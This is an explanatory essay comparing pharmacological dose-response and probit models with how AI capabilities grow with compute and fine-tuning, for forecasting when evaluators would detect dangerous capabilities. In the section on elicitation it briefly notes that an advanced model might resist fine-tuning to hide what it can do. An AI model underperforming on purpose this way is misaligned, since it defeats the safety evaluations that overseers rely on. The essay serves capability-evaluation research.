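# Dose-response models from pharmacology and the compute or fine-tuning at which an AI model shows a dangerous capability

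## Dose and response in drugs, compute and fine-tuning in AI models

Dose-response models are equations that relate the amount of a drug to the size of its effect. Pharmacologists use them to estimate how steeply an effect grows with dose and where it levels off. Companion models of how fast the body removes a drug help explain why the same pill affects two people differently. Like a drug's effect, a language model's skill at a task usually grows with the amount of something, such as the computing used to train it, further training on well-chosen examples, or the time it is given to work on each problem. For some tasks, such as breaking into a corporate network, more skill can make the model dangerous, so it matters how much computing, further training or working time that takes.

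An evaluator who tests a model with limited compute and finds no dangerous capability still has to say what more compute would show. The UK government's AI Security Institute argues that a model's capability is a curve over the compute it spends on a task, and that a score taken while the curve is still rising is only a lower bound. If such curves have a known shape, the evaluator might be able to estimate the rest of the curve from a few measurements at low compute. Pharmacology fits one shape to a very wide range of drugs, which raises the question of whether that shape also fits AI models.

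### From dose to concentration

Pharmacology has two branches. Pharmacokinetics is the study of how the body absorbs a drug, spreads it through the tissues and gets rid of it, or "what the body does to the drug", in the lay phrase used in *Electroencephalogram-based pharmacodynamic measures*. Pharmacodynamics is the study of what the drug does to the body. Researchers need both because the amount a patient takes differs from the amount that reaches the site where the drug acts. The concentration at that site controls the effect (Pharmacology Education Project, 2025), so a plot of effect against dose assumes that dose and concentration move closely together.

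The simplest pharmacokinetic model treats the body as one well-stirred tank, or compartment. An injected dose D spreads instantly and evenly through a volume V, and the body then removes drug at a rate proportional to whatever remains. The concentration C at time t is

C(t) = (D/V) · e^(−kt), with k = CL/V

Here CL is the clearance, the volume of blood or plasma that the body clears of the drug per unit of time, and k is the elimination rate constant. The half-life, the time the concentration takes to halve, is (ln 2)/k, or about 0.693/k. V is the volume the drug would fill if it were as concentrated everywhere as it is in the blood. For a drug that collects in fat, V can be larger than the volume of the patient's body.

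If a person with a volume of 50 L and a clearance of 5 L per hour takes a 500 mg dose, the concentration starts at 10 mg/L, k is 0.1 per hour, and the half-life is 6.9 hours. In a second person with the same volume but half the clearance, the same dose also starts at 10 mg/L, but the half-life is 13.9 hours. After a day, the second person has 3.0 mg/L in the blood, compared with 0.9 mg/L for the first.

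Total exposure, the area under the curve of concentration over time, is D/CL for an injected drug. The first person's exposure is 100 mg·h/L, and the second's is 200 because their clearance is half as high. Doctors and drug developers base the dosing of most drugs on exposure, according to *Simplifying Pharmacokinetics, Applying it to Drug and Dosage Form Development*. Such differences between people are common. LibreTexts' *Pharmacokinetics I*, an open textbook chapter, lists genetics, age, disease and contact with other chemicals (including food and smoke) as reasons people break drugs down at different rates.

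### From concentration to effect

The Hill curve turns a concentration into a response E:

E = E0 + (Emax − E0) · C^n / (EC50^n + C^n)

E0 is the baseline, the response without any drug. Emax is the ceiling, which the response approaches as the concentration grows without limit. EC50 is the concentration that produces a response halfway between the baseline and the ceiling. The Hill coefficient n sets how steep the curve is. A drug is potent if its EC50 is low and efficacious if its Emax is high, so a drug can act at very low concentrations and still have only a small maximum effect.

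With a baseline of 0, a ceiling of 100, a midpoint of 10 and n = 2, doses that produce concentrations of 5, 10, 20 and 40 give responses of 20, 50, 80 and 94. The first two doublings add 30 points each and the last adds 14. Plotted against the logarithm of the dose, the curve is a flattened S. If the units are mg/L, the two patients above both start at a response of 50. After 6.9 hours, the first patient's response has fallen to 20. The second patient still has 7.1 mg/L in the blood and a response of 33.

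The Hill coefficient n determines how steeply the response rises, and so how much warning an evaluator gets. Going from 10% to 90% of the full gain takes an 81-fold increase in concentration when n is 1, a 9-fold increase when n is 2, and about a 4-fold increase when n is 3. StatPearls (2025), a medical reference, describes coefficients above 3 as close to "all or none". If AI capability followed a Hill curve with n = 2 in some input, a tenfold increase in that input could take a model from 10% to over 90% of the full gain.

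Someone setting a safety limit usually fixes a level of response and wants the dose that produces it. Solving the Hill equation for the concentration that gives a response E* yields

C = EC50 · [(E* − E0) / (Emax − E*)]^(1/n)

In the example, a response of 50 needs a concentration of 10. If the ceiling drops from 100 to 60 and nothing else changes, the same response needs a concentration of 22. If the ceiling is 50 or less, no dose produces that response. The threshold dose therefore depends on the ceiling, which is the part of the curve that is hardest to estimate from small doses. At concentrations of 1 and 2, the original curve gives responses of 1.0 and 3.8, and a curve with a ceiling of 50 and a midpoint of 7.1 gives 1.0 and 3.7. Hardly any real experiment could distinguish the two curves from those responses.

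Pharmacologists can have too few measurements to fit a full dose-response curve. *Integrating PBPK Simulation and In Vitro Pharmacodynamics* measured how the HIV drug efavirenz stresses liver cells at only four concentrations, too few to estimate the curve's midpoint, ceiling and steepness together. The researchers set the midpoint at 15 micromolar as a working value and estimated the other two.

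The way drugs act partly justifies the formula. A drug molecule binds to a receptor, the molecule through which it works, and can come loose again. Once binding and unbinding balance, the fraction of receptors occupied at drug concentration C is C/(Kd + C), where Kd is the concentration that occupies half of them. The body has a limited number of receptors, so binding saturates. If the response is proportional to occupancy, the result is a Hill curve with n = 1.

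The general version, with n free to vary, has a weaker theoretical basis. *Drug Combinations* presents it as an empirical model, motivated by saturation and by the difficulty of measuring anything at the site of action. Hill also had empirical grounds when he introduced the function in 1910 to describe how hemoglobin takes up oxygen. *A single unified model for fitting simple to complex receptor response data* shows that the function is equivalent to a logistic function of the logarithm of concentration. Logistic curves fit many things that have no receptors, so a good fit to AI results would be useful for prediction but poor evidence of a receptor-like mechanism.

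### Training, testing and elicitation

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. In pretraining, the developer runs a vast amount of text through the network and adjusts the numbers to improve its predictions of the next token (a word or piece of a word). The pretraining loss is the average error in these predictions, and researchers often use it to measure a model's general strength. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used in this training.

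Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of data. *Deployment Corrections* (2023), a framework for responding to incidents with advanced models, describes fine-tuning both as something that might make a model dangerous in certain domains and as a way to remove dangerous capabilities. This makes fine-tuning a little unlike a drug. A milligram of aspirin always contains the same substance, but a thousand training examples can change a model in almost any way, so an amount of fine-tuning means little without specifying the data.

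Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it works on a task, and evaluators usually count it in tokens. They can raise it without changing the model, by letting the model reason for longer, try again after a failure, or take more steps with its tools.

Elicitation means bringing out an ability that a model already has. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists methods such as better prompts, access to a command line or the internet, and generating several answers and keeping the best. Another method is an agent scaffold, a program that guides the model through repeated steps of acting and revising. The institute notes that such methods can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

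Pharmacologists would call this a dose ratio, which is the dose needed after an intervention divided by the dose needed without it, for the same response. The institute does not use the term. Good elicitation would have a dose ratio of 0.05 to 0.2 for training compute.

Teaching, by contrast, gives a model an ability it did not have. Fine-tuning can do either, and a rising score is compatible with both.

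A capability evaluation is a test of what a model can do. For dangerous capabilities, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a sequence in which analysts first determine the level of capability at which access to a model would significantly help someone cause severe harm. Evaluators then measure when a model reaches that level, which works only if they elicit enough of its ability. According to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), fine-tuning on demonstrations can leave a capability hidden because the data are too poor or too narrow, because the optimization fails, or because an advanced model "resists" the training to conceal what it can do. It therefore makes sense to treat test results as estimates of a lower bound, as *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) does in its mathematical model of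 AI development.

A test score is also not a direct measure of danger. Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, counts a skill as a dangerous capability only when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm. Medicine has a similar problem. Doctors prescribe drugs that lower blood pressure in order to prevent strokes, and the advice in StatPearls is to treat the patient and not the lab value. A benchmark score is like the lab value, so even a perfect dose-response curve for it would not show what score corresponds to real harm.

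### The comparison so far

No published work appears to make the full comparison, which treats compute and fine-tuning as doses and extends to ceilings, clearance and receptors. A few papers borrow a term or a curve from pharmacology, mostly for inputs other than compute and fine-tuning.

The most developed of these is by Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*. Activation steering means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it writes, to push its behavior toward or away from some trait. The dose is the strength of the added pattern. Pinto varied the dose for six models in two settings, ordinary chat and tool-using agents, and fitted four-parameter S-curves to the responses. Earlier work had compared the settings by dividing the effect in agents by the effect in chat at a single dose. Pinto found that this ratio depended heavily on the dose. For Llama-3.1-8B,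 a small open model, it ranged from 0.067 to 1.108, so steering looked far weaker in the agent setting at one dose and slightly stronger at another.

The settings were easier to tell apart by their midpoints. Gemma-3-12B, another open model, reached half its maximal effect in the agent setting at 62% of the dose it needed in chat. Such shifts probably matter when comparing two AI models at one test budget. The particular S-curve had less support than the shift in midpoint, since it fit best among the shapes Pinto tried in only one of five cases.

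*Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) uses something closer to a dose, measured in tokens. The experiments repeatedly feed a language model's output back to it, inject some text, and record whether the run switches to a different outcome. The "behavioral ED50" is the number of injected tokens at which the fitted curve reaches 50% switching. Because it is defined by a fixed level of response, it resembles a safety threshold more than an EC50, which is defined by the midpoint between baseline and ceiling.

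*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) borrows the term "dose-response curves" from pharmacology but not the models behind it. It reports these curves for steering language models toward values such as care and fairness, finds them nearly straight over the range tested, and summarizes each by its slope, without describing a maximum effect.

The table below extends the comparison to compute and fine-tuning. Its rows are proposals to be tested, and none of them comes from these three papers.

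| Pharmacology | Proposed counterpart in AI | What would have to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Dose | Training compute in FLOP, fine-tuning in examples or tokens, or test-time compute in tokens | Equal amounts have roughly equal effects on comparable models |
| Midpoint | The amount of that input at which a score has made half its gain | The estimate stays put when evaluators add larger amounts |
| Ceiling | The score a model approaches as the input grows | Scores flatten within a range that someone can afford to test |
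| Clearance | The rate at which later training wears away an ability or behavior | Loss follows a regular course, as elimination of a drug does |
| Individual variation | Differences between models, or between training runs with equal compute | The spread is stable enough to estimate from a sample |
| Receptor | Some limited structure in the model that the input acts on | Researchers can identify it, and its limits explain the ceiling |

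A developer can substitute one input for another, which is a problem for the dose row even though it looks like the easiest. The institute's figure of five to twenty times is one sign of this. Another is that improvements in capability come increasingly from refinements after pretraining, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international scientific review of that name. A curve drawn against pretraining compute alone would miss part of the dose.

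The evidence for a ceiling is mixed so far. Every model that the AI Security Institute tested on HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, leveled off within the standard budget, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. On two simulated networks built for testing cyberattacks, the institute saw no plateau between 10 million and 100 million tokens, and the tenfold increase brought gains of up to 59%.

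When dose-response data show no plateau, a pharmacologist can use a linear or log-linear model, in which the effect has no limit. *Implementation of pharmacokinetic and pharmacodynamic strategies in early research phases* treats an apparent lack of a maximal effect as a reason to choose these models. A missing plateau is a bigger problem for someone evaluating an AI model, because the data then put no upper limit on what a larger budget would show. Looking for a plateau also takes a lot of testing, since the AI Security Institute found that a reliable estimate of a ceiling requires many tasks and several repeats of each.

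There are three possible answers to how far the comparison holds. The first is that capability follows a saturating curve as compute or fine-tuning increases, so an evaluator who tests enough doses can estimate its ceiling. The second is that there is no single threshold dose, only a probability that a given training run produces the capability. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) contains an early, related idea, tying FLOP to the likelihood of dangerous capabilities. The third is that the comparison fails, because a drug's effect levels off when the drug runs out of receptors, and an AI model has no equivalent of a fixed number of receptors.

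## The case for a saturating curve with a measurable ceiling

Researchers have fitted saturating S-shaped curves to the effects of three inputs on AI performance: the number of parameters that fine-tuning adjusts, the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the compute used for pretraining. They mostly measured ordinary skills such as mathematics, so their results apply to dangerous capabilities only if those grow similarly.

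### Fine-tuning a few parameters

Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers in its network. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) measured how much of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version closed when researchers trained only a few randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters closed up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. A logistic curve fitted the relationship between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap closed. The pattern held across task formats, subject areas, model sizes and model families, and it also held when test-time compute increased.

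If the logistic is a function of the logarithm of the number of parameters, it is a Hill curve, and the published ranges give a rough idea of how steep it is. Going from 50% at 100 parameters to 95% at 10,000 requires a Hill coefficient of about 0.64, though other readings of the ranges give coefficients from 0.4 to 1.3. At 0.64, the number of parameters has to grow almost a thousandfold for recovery to climb from 10% to 90%. An evaluator increasing the number of parameters tenfold at a time would see that rise spread over about three steps, which would give warning of the capability.

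The researchers measured the ceiling of this curve directly, as the score after full fine-tuning, so it needs no extrapolation. This makes the result unusually solid, but the ceiling applies only to one training method and one dataset, and better data could produce a higher score.

*Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar result for a much smaller language model, bert-tiny, which has 4.4 million parameters and was fine-tuned to judge whether film reviews are positive. The researchers trained a short list of numbers, which a fixed random map converted into changes to 413,314 parameters. As the list got longer, training went from failure to success over a narrow range of lengths. The midpoint was roughly 1,800 to 2,600 numbers, or 0.43% to 0.62% of the number of parameters being changed. Small networks trained from scratch needed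 14% to 32%, but the comparison is loose because the networks also differed in their data, training budget and criterion for success.

A dose counted in parameters is hard to compare with a number of training examples or a prompt. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) converted all three to bits. They define the complexity of a task at a given score as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score using the model's weights. This is a threshold dose measured in bits, although they do not call it that. Nobody can compute the shortest program, so they built short ones and used their lengths as upper bounds.

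A 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong scores on some of the tasks, which covered mathematics, translation and following instructions. For comparison, 10,000 parameters stored at 16 bits each take up 20 kilobytes. But models that had only been pretrained typically needed programs of megabytes to gigabytes before their scores leveled off. A small dose may therefore bring out much of an ability while the plateau is still several orders of magnitude away. Post-training, which turns a pretrained model into a usable assistant, cut the required program length by several orders of magnitude.

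Doses this small probably work only if the model already has the ability, since *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical before fine-tuning, so an evaluator cannot rely on the starting score to tell them apart.

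### Reinforcement learning and the Hill equation

The most direct evidence that an early fit can predict later performance comes from reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems, a checker scores the answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, model the result as

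R = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

R is the pass rate, the share of attempts that are correct, and R0 is its value before training. C is the compute used so far, measured in GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour). A is the ceiling, Cmid is the compute that produces half the total gain, and B sets the steepness. Multiplying the top and bottom of the fraction by C^B gives

R = R0 + (A − R0) · C^B / (Cmid^B + C^B)

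This is the Hill equation, with R0 as the baseline, A as Emax, Cmid as EC50 and B as the Hill coefficient. Khatri and colleagues drew on the scaling laws used in pretraining, and their equation matches the pharmacological one only in its algebraic form. They chose this form because it gave more stable fits than a power law, the usual choice for pretraining loss.

The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. The researchers held back 1,000 problems and had the model answer each one 16 times after every 100 training steps. They usually left the first 1,500 or so GPU-hours out of the fit because including them made the estimates less stable.

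In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the scores up to 100,000. For Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the results up to 45,000. In many smaller runs, fits to the first 8,000 GPU-hours also matched the results up to 16,000. The estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02 in either direction across three repeats of the same training run.

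These are real forecasts, much better than an evaluator's guess, but they extrapolate only a short way. The largest run had already covered a thirtyfold range of compute when the researchers predicted the next doubling, and the longest extrapolation, for Scout, reached 2.8 times the fitted compute. The close matches also come from training methods that remained stable. Some design choices became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours, and a smooth curve would do little to forecast those runs.

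The ceiling also depends on the training method. In one comparison using the same model and problems, computing the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Raising the limit on output length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling. In pharmacological terms, the longer limit is less potent but more efficacious. An evaluator who compared the two limits only at low compute would choose the shorter one, despite its lower ceiling. Khatri and colleagues therefore want to compare methods by their fitted curves.

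A ceiling measured in a safety evaluation applies only to that model trained in that way. If an evaluator finds a ceiling of 0.52 and someone else corrects the numerical precision used in training, the model can exceed 0.52 on the same problems with the same amount of compute.

Khatri and colleagues report a steepness, B, of about 2 for their final method, so compute would have to grow ninefold to take the model from 10% to 90% of its total gain. This curve is far steeper than the one for randomly chosen parameters, but the two inputs are so different that the comparison may not mean much.

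### The best scores at each level of pretraining compute

To get around the dependence on method, researchers can fit a curve to the best of many models trained in different ways. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 5,000 existing test results and 2,000 new ones for models from 2022 to 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated a "capability boundary", the score that 98% of post-trained models with a given amount of pretraining compute do not exceed. This resembles a dose-response curve for the most responsive patients, which is more useful for safety than a curve for the average patient.

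Zhang and colleagues model the boundary as a logistic function of the logarithm of compute, so it is another Hill curve. At 10^24 FLOP, they estimate it at 0.83 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 0.54 on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. These estimates describe what good post-training has achieved so far with that much compute. They note that a model family missing from the data could do better.

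Pretrained models with more compute sometimes scored lower than those with less, while the boundary for post-trained models rose much more consistently. Pretrained models were already close to that boundary on knowledge-heavy tests such as MMLU-Pro, but far below it on mathematics and instruction following. On those tasks, testing only the pretrained model would have badly underestimated what it could do after post-training.

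To test whether the boundaries last, Zhang and colleagues divided open models into four periods from mid-2022 to March 2025. They fitted a boundary to each period and checked it against the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. These four cover difficult reasoning, graduate-level science, multi-step reasoning in stories and broad knowledge. On mathematics, and to a lesser extent on instruction following, too many newer models exceeded the old boundary. The mathematics boundary kept rising at the same level of compute.

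The stability is encouraging, but each new period lasted only about three months. The researchers also restricted the test to amounts of compute that both periods covered, to avoid extrapolation. The test therefore shows that the curve holds for new models within that range, but not whether it would hold for a model with ten times as much compute as any before it.

The results also don't show that the S-shape is clearly better than other shapes. Averaged over the benchmarks, the S-curve missed the intended coverage by 2.2 percentage points in the following period. A more flexible rising curve missed by 2.4 points, and a flat line that ignored compute missed by 3.6. The S-curve is simple and predicts at least as well as the alternatives. That may be enough for an evaluator working within the tested range, but not for estimating the ceiling, which depends on what happens beyond that range.

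### How far early data determine the ceiling

The main objection is that curves with very different ceilings can fit the same early results, just as curves with ceilings of 50 and 100 both fit the low-dose drug responses. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Khatri and colleagues' equation with a log-linear law, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and coding. They fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute.

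Within the fitted range, both laws explained more than 99% of the variation in scores on average, and their curves were often nearly indistinguishable. Beyond that range, predictions for mathematics and for the average over all tests were highly reliable up to about twice the compute, but predictions for coding and planning were more erratic. The model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the model trained on both subjects leveled off on several tests, where the log-linear law increasingly overestimated its scores.

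The difference between mathematics and the other subjects suggests that dangerous capabilities will be hard to forecast. Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to scores on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems, and such scores are probably the easiest to predict. A developer who trains a model on mathematics and worries about its skill at cyberattacks faces a problem more like the one Cheng and colleagues faced when they predicted planning scores.

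Cheng and colleagues also explain why both laws fit so well. In their simplified model, a language model picks a strategy for a problem and then carries it out. Once it stops getting better at carrying strategies out, its score depends on the probability that it picks a valid one. Both laws closely approximate the growth in that probability over a limited stretch of training. The error bounds that Cheng and colleagues calculate stay below 1% when the probability rises by up to 30 percentage points. A close fit over such a stretch is therefore weak evidence about where the curve ends up.

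For example, suppose the true curve has a baseline R0 = 0.20, a ceiling A = 0.60, a midpoint Cmid = 10,000 GPU-hours and a slope B = 1, and an evaluator measures the score at 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 GPU-hours. A log-linear law that adds 0.067 per doubling of GPU-hours fits all three scores. An S-curve with the same baseline but a ceiling of 1.00, a midpoint of about 57,000 GPU-hours and a slope of 0.66 comes within 0.01 of each score.

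| GPU-hours | S-curve, ceiling 0.60 | S-curve, ceiling 1.00 | Log-linear law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 10,000 | 0.400 | 0.392 | 0.400 |
| 20,000 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| 40,000 | 0.520 | 0.553 | 0.533 |
| 80,000 | 0.556 | 0.644 | 0.600 |
| 160,000 | 0.576 | 0.731 | 0.667 |

At 160,000 GPU-hours, the log-linear law gives a score of 0.67 and the true curve gives 0.58. If the model became dangerous at a score of 0.65, the log-linear law would put the threshold at about 135,000 GPU-hours, the S-curve with the higher ceiling would put it below 90,000, and the true curve would never reach 0.65. The evaluator could not tell which curve is right from the three measurements, even though they span the midpoint of the true curve.

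Real data show the same trade-off between the ceiling and the midpoint. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) describes 492 fits of a Hill curve to the performance of activation probes, small classifiers that detect a property from a model's internal activity. The dose was the number of training examples, from 10 upward. Of the 424 curves that were not flat, 143 had a midpoint whose 95% interval spanned more than a factor of ten. About half of the 99 curves still climbing at 590 examples had an interval this wide, because a higher ceiling with a later midpoint fitted about as well as a lower ceiling with an earlier one.

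In one study, researchers went on to check the ceilings against longer training, and the ceilings were badly wrong. Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, removed whole layers from four language models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. This left the models with at most 7% of their original scores in mathematics. The researchers then fine-tuned them to recover the lost skills, starting with short pilot runs of 30,000, 100,000 and 300,000 tokens for each of six kinds of data. From the pilots, they estimated a recovery curve for each skill:

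gain = a · (1 − e^(−x/τ))

Here x is the effective number of training tokens for the skill, a is the ceiling on the gain, and τ sets how slowly the gain approaches that ceiling. This is a saturating exponential rather than a Hill curve, but the same question applies to its ceiling.

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the fitted ceiling in mathematics was 10% of the original score, but a longer run of 4.48 million tokens reached 29%. For SmolLM2-1.7B, the ceiling was 4% and the longer run reached 34%. The curve overestimated recovery for Llama-3.2-1B, predicting a full recovery by 4.48 million tokens when the model recovered only 58%. Dhoka and colleagues conclude that short pilot runs cannot show whether a skill is recovering slowly or is stuck.

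The longer run was a smaller jump from the pilots than its total size suggests, because it divided its tokens evenly among the six kinds of data. It included about 750,000 tokens of mathematics, 2.5 times the largest mathematics pilot. Other kinds of data may have helped with mathematics too. Even so, the run exceeded two of the supposed ceilings at about 2.5 times the largest pilot dose, and Khatri and colleagues extrapolated successfully over a larger factor, 2.8.

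### What a fair test would require

Defenders of saturating curves can reasonably reply that the pruning pilots were too weak to test the idea. The researchers ran each pilot once and scored it on only 60 mathematics problems. Ceilings of 10% and 4% of the original scores are about three and one correct answers out of 60, so one lucky or unlucky answer could have changed them a lot. By contrast, Khatri and colleagues collected 16,000 answers at each measurement and took dozens of measurements in their longest run. Drug trials with three doses and a handful of patients also estimate Emax poorly, but this doesn't show that drugs have no maximum effect.

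Defenders can add that evaluators can tell from a careful fit when it is unreliable. For the activation probes, wide intervals identify many of the curves whose midpoints nobody should trust. An evaluator who gets such intervals can report that the ceiling is unknown and keep testing. Evaluators who repeat the tests every time compute doubles also need to forecast only the next doubling, and the reinforcement-learning results support forecasts of about that length, at least in mathematics.

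These are good replies, but they support short forecasts better than ceilings. Khatri and colleagues' successful predictions don't show that their ceiling of 0.61 is correct, because a curve with a somewhat different ceiling might have predicted the next doubling almost as well. In the invented example, the log-linear law differs from the true curve by only 0.013 after one doubling beyond the data, which is less than the 0.02 by which the fitted ceilings varied between repeats of the same training.

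A fair test would therefore need to extrapolate much further. After three doublings, the same two laws differ by 0.09, which a careful experiment should be able to detect. The researchers would choose the training method, the fitting procedure and the rival curves in advance, fit every curve to the first eighth of the compute, and publish predictions with intervals before looking at the rest. They would repeat the training several times and count unstable runs as failed predictions. They would also include tasks unlike the training problems, because Cheng and colleagues found forecasts brittle on such tasks.

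A first version might need almost no new compute, because Khatri and colleagues already have a run of 100,000 GPU-hours. They could fit an S-curve and a log-linear law to the first 12,500 GPU-hours and see which better predicts the final score. If the S-curve won clearly, and did so again on other tasks, an evaluator could place some trust in its ceiling. But if the interval for the ceiling ran from 0.6 to 1.0, the evaluator would have no useful upper limit and would have to buy more compute to find one.

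## The case for treating the threshold as a probability across training runs

A saturating curve describes a score that rises gradually. But a model might instead either have a capability or lack it, depending on chance during training. More compute would then make a training run more likely to produce the capability, but there would be no fixed amount at which it appears. Toxicologists have worked with all-or-nothing responses like this for about a century, because the outcome they record is often death.

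### Individual tolerance

Insulin lowers blood sugar by an amount that a researcher can measure in each rabbit, so its effect is a graded response. Death from a poison is an all-or-nothing, or quantal, response. It doesn't show how strongly the poison acted on a rabbit, so the researcher can only count how many rabbits die at each dose.

To explain such counts, Finney (1952), in *Probit Analysis*, assumes that each individual has a tolerance, a dose below which it does not respond and above which it does. Tolerances differ between individuals, partly because of differences in clearance. If f(λ) describes how common each tolerance λ is, the share of the population that responds to a dose D is the share with tolerances below D:

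P(D) = ∫₀ᴰ f(λ) dλ

The population's dose-response curve is therefore the cumulative distribution of its members' tolerances. One of Finney's examples is an experiment in which Martin sprayed batches of about 50 aphids with rotenone, an insecticide, and counted those that could no longer walk more than a few steps. None of the 49 aphids sprayed without rotenone were affected. The last column of the table gives a Hill curve with a midpoint of 4.9 mg/L and a coefficient of 3.

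| Rotenone (mg/L) | Aphids affected | Share affected | Hill curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 6 of 50 | 12% | 13% |
| 3.8 | 16 of 48 | 33% | 32% |
| 5.1 | 24 of 46 | 52% | 53% |
| 7.7 | 42 of 49 | 86% | 80% |
| 10.2 | 44 of 50 | 88% | 90% |

The Hill curve fits well, even though the experiment counted each aphid as either affected or not. The percentages alone don't show whether more rotenone affected more aphids or affected every aphid a little more strongly. Average AI scores are ambiguous in the same way. An average of 50% across ten training runs could come from ten models that each solve about half the problems, or from five that solve every problem and five that solve none.

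The median effective dose, or ED50, is the dose that produces a given effect in half of the population, as StatPearls' *ED50* (2024) defines it. When the effect is death, it is the median lethal dose, or LD50. To estimate it, toxicologists often use the probit model, which assumes that the logarithms of the tolerances follow a normal distribution:

P(D) = Φ((log₁₀ D − μ)/σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ is the logarithm of the ED50, and σ measures how much tolerances vary. The probit of a percentage is 5 + (log₁₀ D − μ)/σ, so plotting probits against log dose gives a straight line. For the aphids, this line gives an ED50 of about 4.9 mg/L and a σ of about 0.24, so 95% of aphids have tolerances between roughly 1.7 and 14 mg/L.

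The S-shape can come entirely from differences between individuals. In *Dose-Incidence Relationships Derived from Superposition of Distributions of Individual Susceptibility*, Lutz, Lutz and Andersen consider a chemical that damages proteins in direct proportion to its dose, and assume that cells differ in how much damage they can survive, with most cells near the average. The share of cells that die then follows an S-curve, even though the damage does not. Likewise, an S-curve fitted to many AI models would be little evidence of how the capability grows in any one of them.

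Toxicologists used to describe a poison by its minimal lethal dose. Finney quotes Trevan, who pointed out in 1927 that this implies some dose kills all or most animals of a species while slightly smaller doses kill none, and that anyone who had measured toxicity knew this was false. Treating a capability as absent below some number of FLOP and present above it means assuming something similar about training runs.

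### Sudden jumps and chance

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the jumps in score came from the researchers' choice of metric. For example, if an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only when all ten are right, raising the accuracy per token from 80% to 90% to 99% raises the score from 11% to 35% to 90%.

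According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, the choice of metric explains some reported jumps, but others also appear in continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that some smooth metrics suit multiple-choice tests badly, because they can improve even when a model gets no better at telling right options from wrong ones.

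*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) disagrees with both sides, arguing that many of the jumps are real but do not happen at a fixed size. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting values and the order in which it reads its training data. Most scaling studies train one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small models at each size on an addition task and 250 on a counting task, changing only the seed. The addition models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers.

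At many sizes, the results for addition fell into two clusters, with some models generalizing well to the longer problems and others poorly. As the models got larger, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The share of models with more than 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, as did the average accuracy of those models. A researcher who trained one model at each size could see a sudden jump or a fairly steady rise, depending on which cluster each model fell into.

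Zhao and colleagues then checked whether the two clusters came from the metric. The clusters remained when the team replaced exact-match accuracy with a continuous measure, the model's loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, averaged over the test problems.

Zhao and colleagues did find one real threshold, a model size below which every run failed. Successful runs first appeared in models with three layers or, in a separate series, two attention heads per layer (an attention head is a part of the network that relates tokens to one another). Success became the most common result only at larger sizes. This threshold matters most for safety because it is the smallest size at which training can produce the capability. An evaluator who trains only one model per size will probably overestimate it. The threshold also depends on the training data, and Zhao and colleagues cite evidence that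 fine-tuning on a task can make the capability emerge in smaller models.

More scale did not always help. On the counting task, the probability of success fell over some range of widths before it rose again.

### Evidence from language models

Training a large language model from scratch hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. They reset the weights in its last attention layer and output layer to random values, then continued training the whole model on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. The dose is the share of MMLU questions in the training data.

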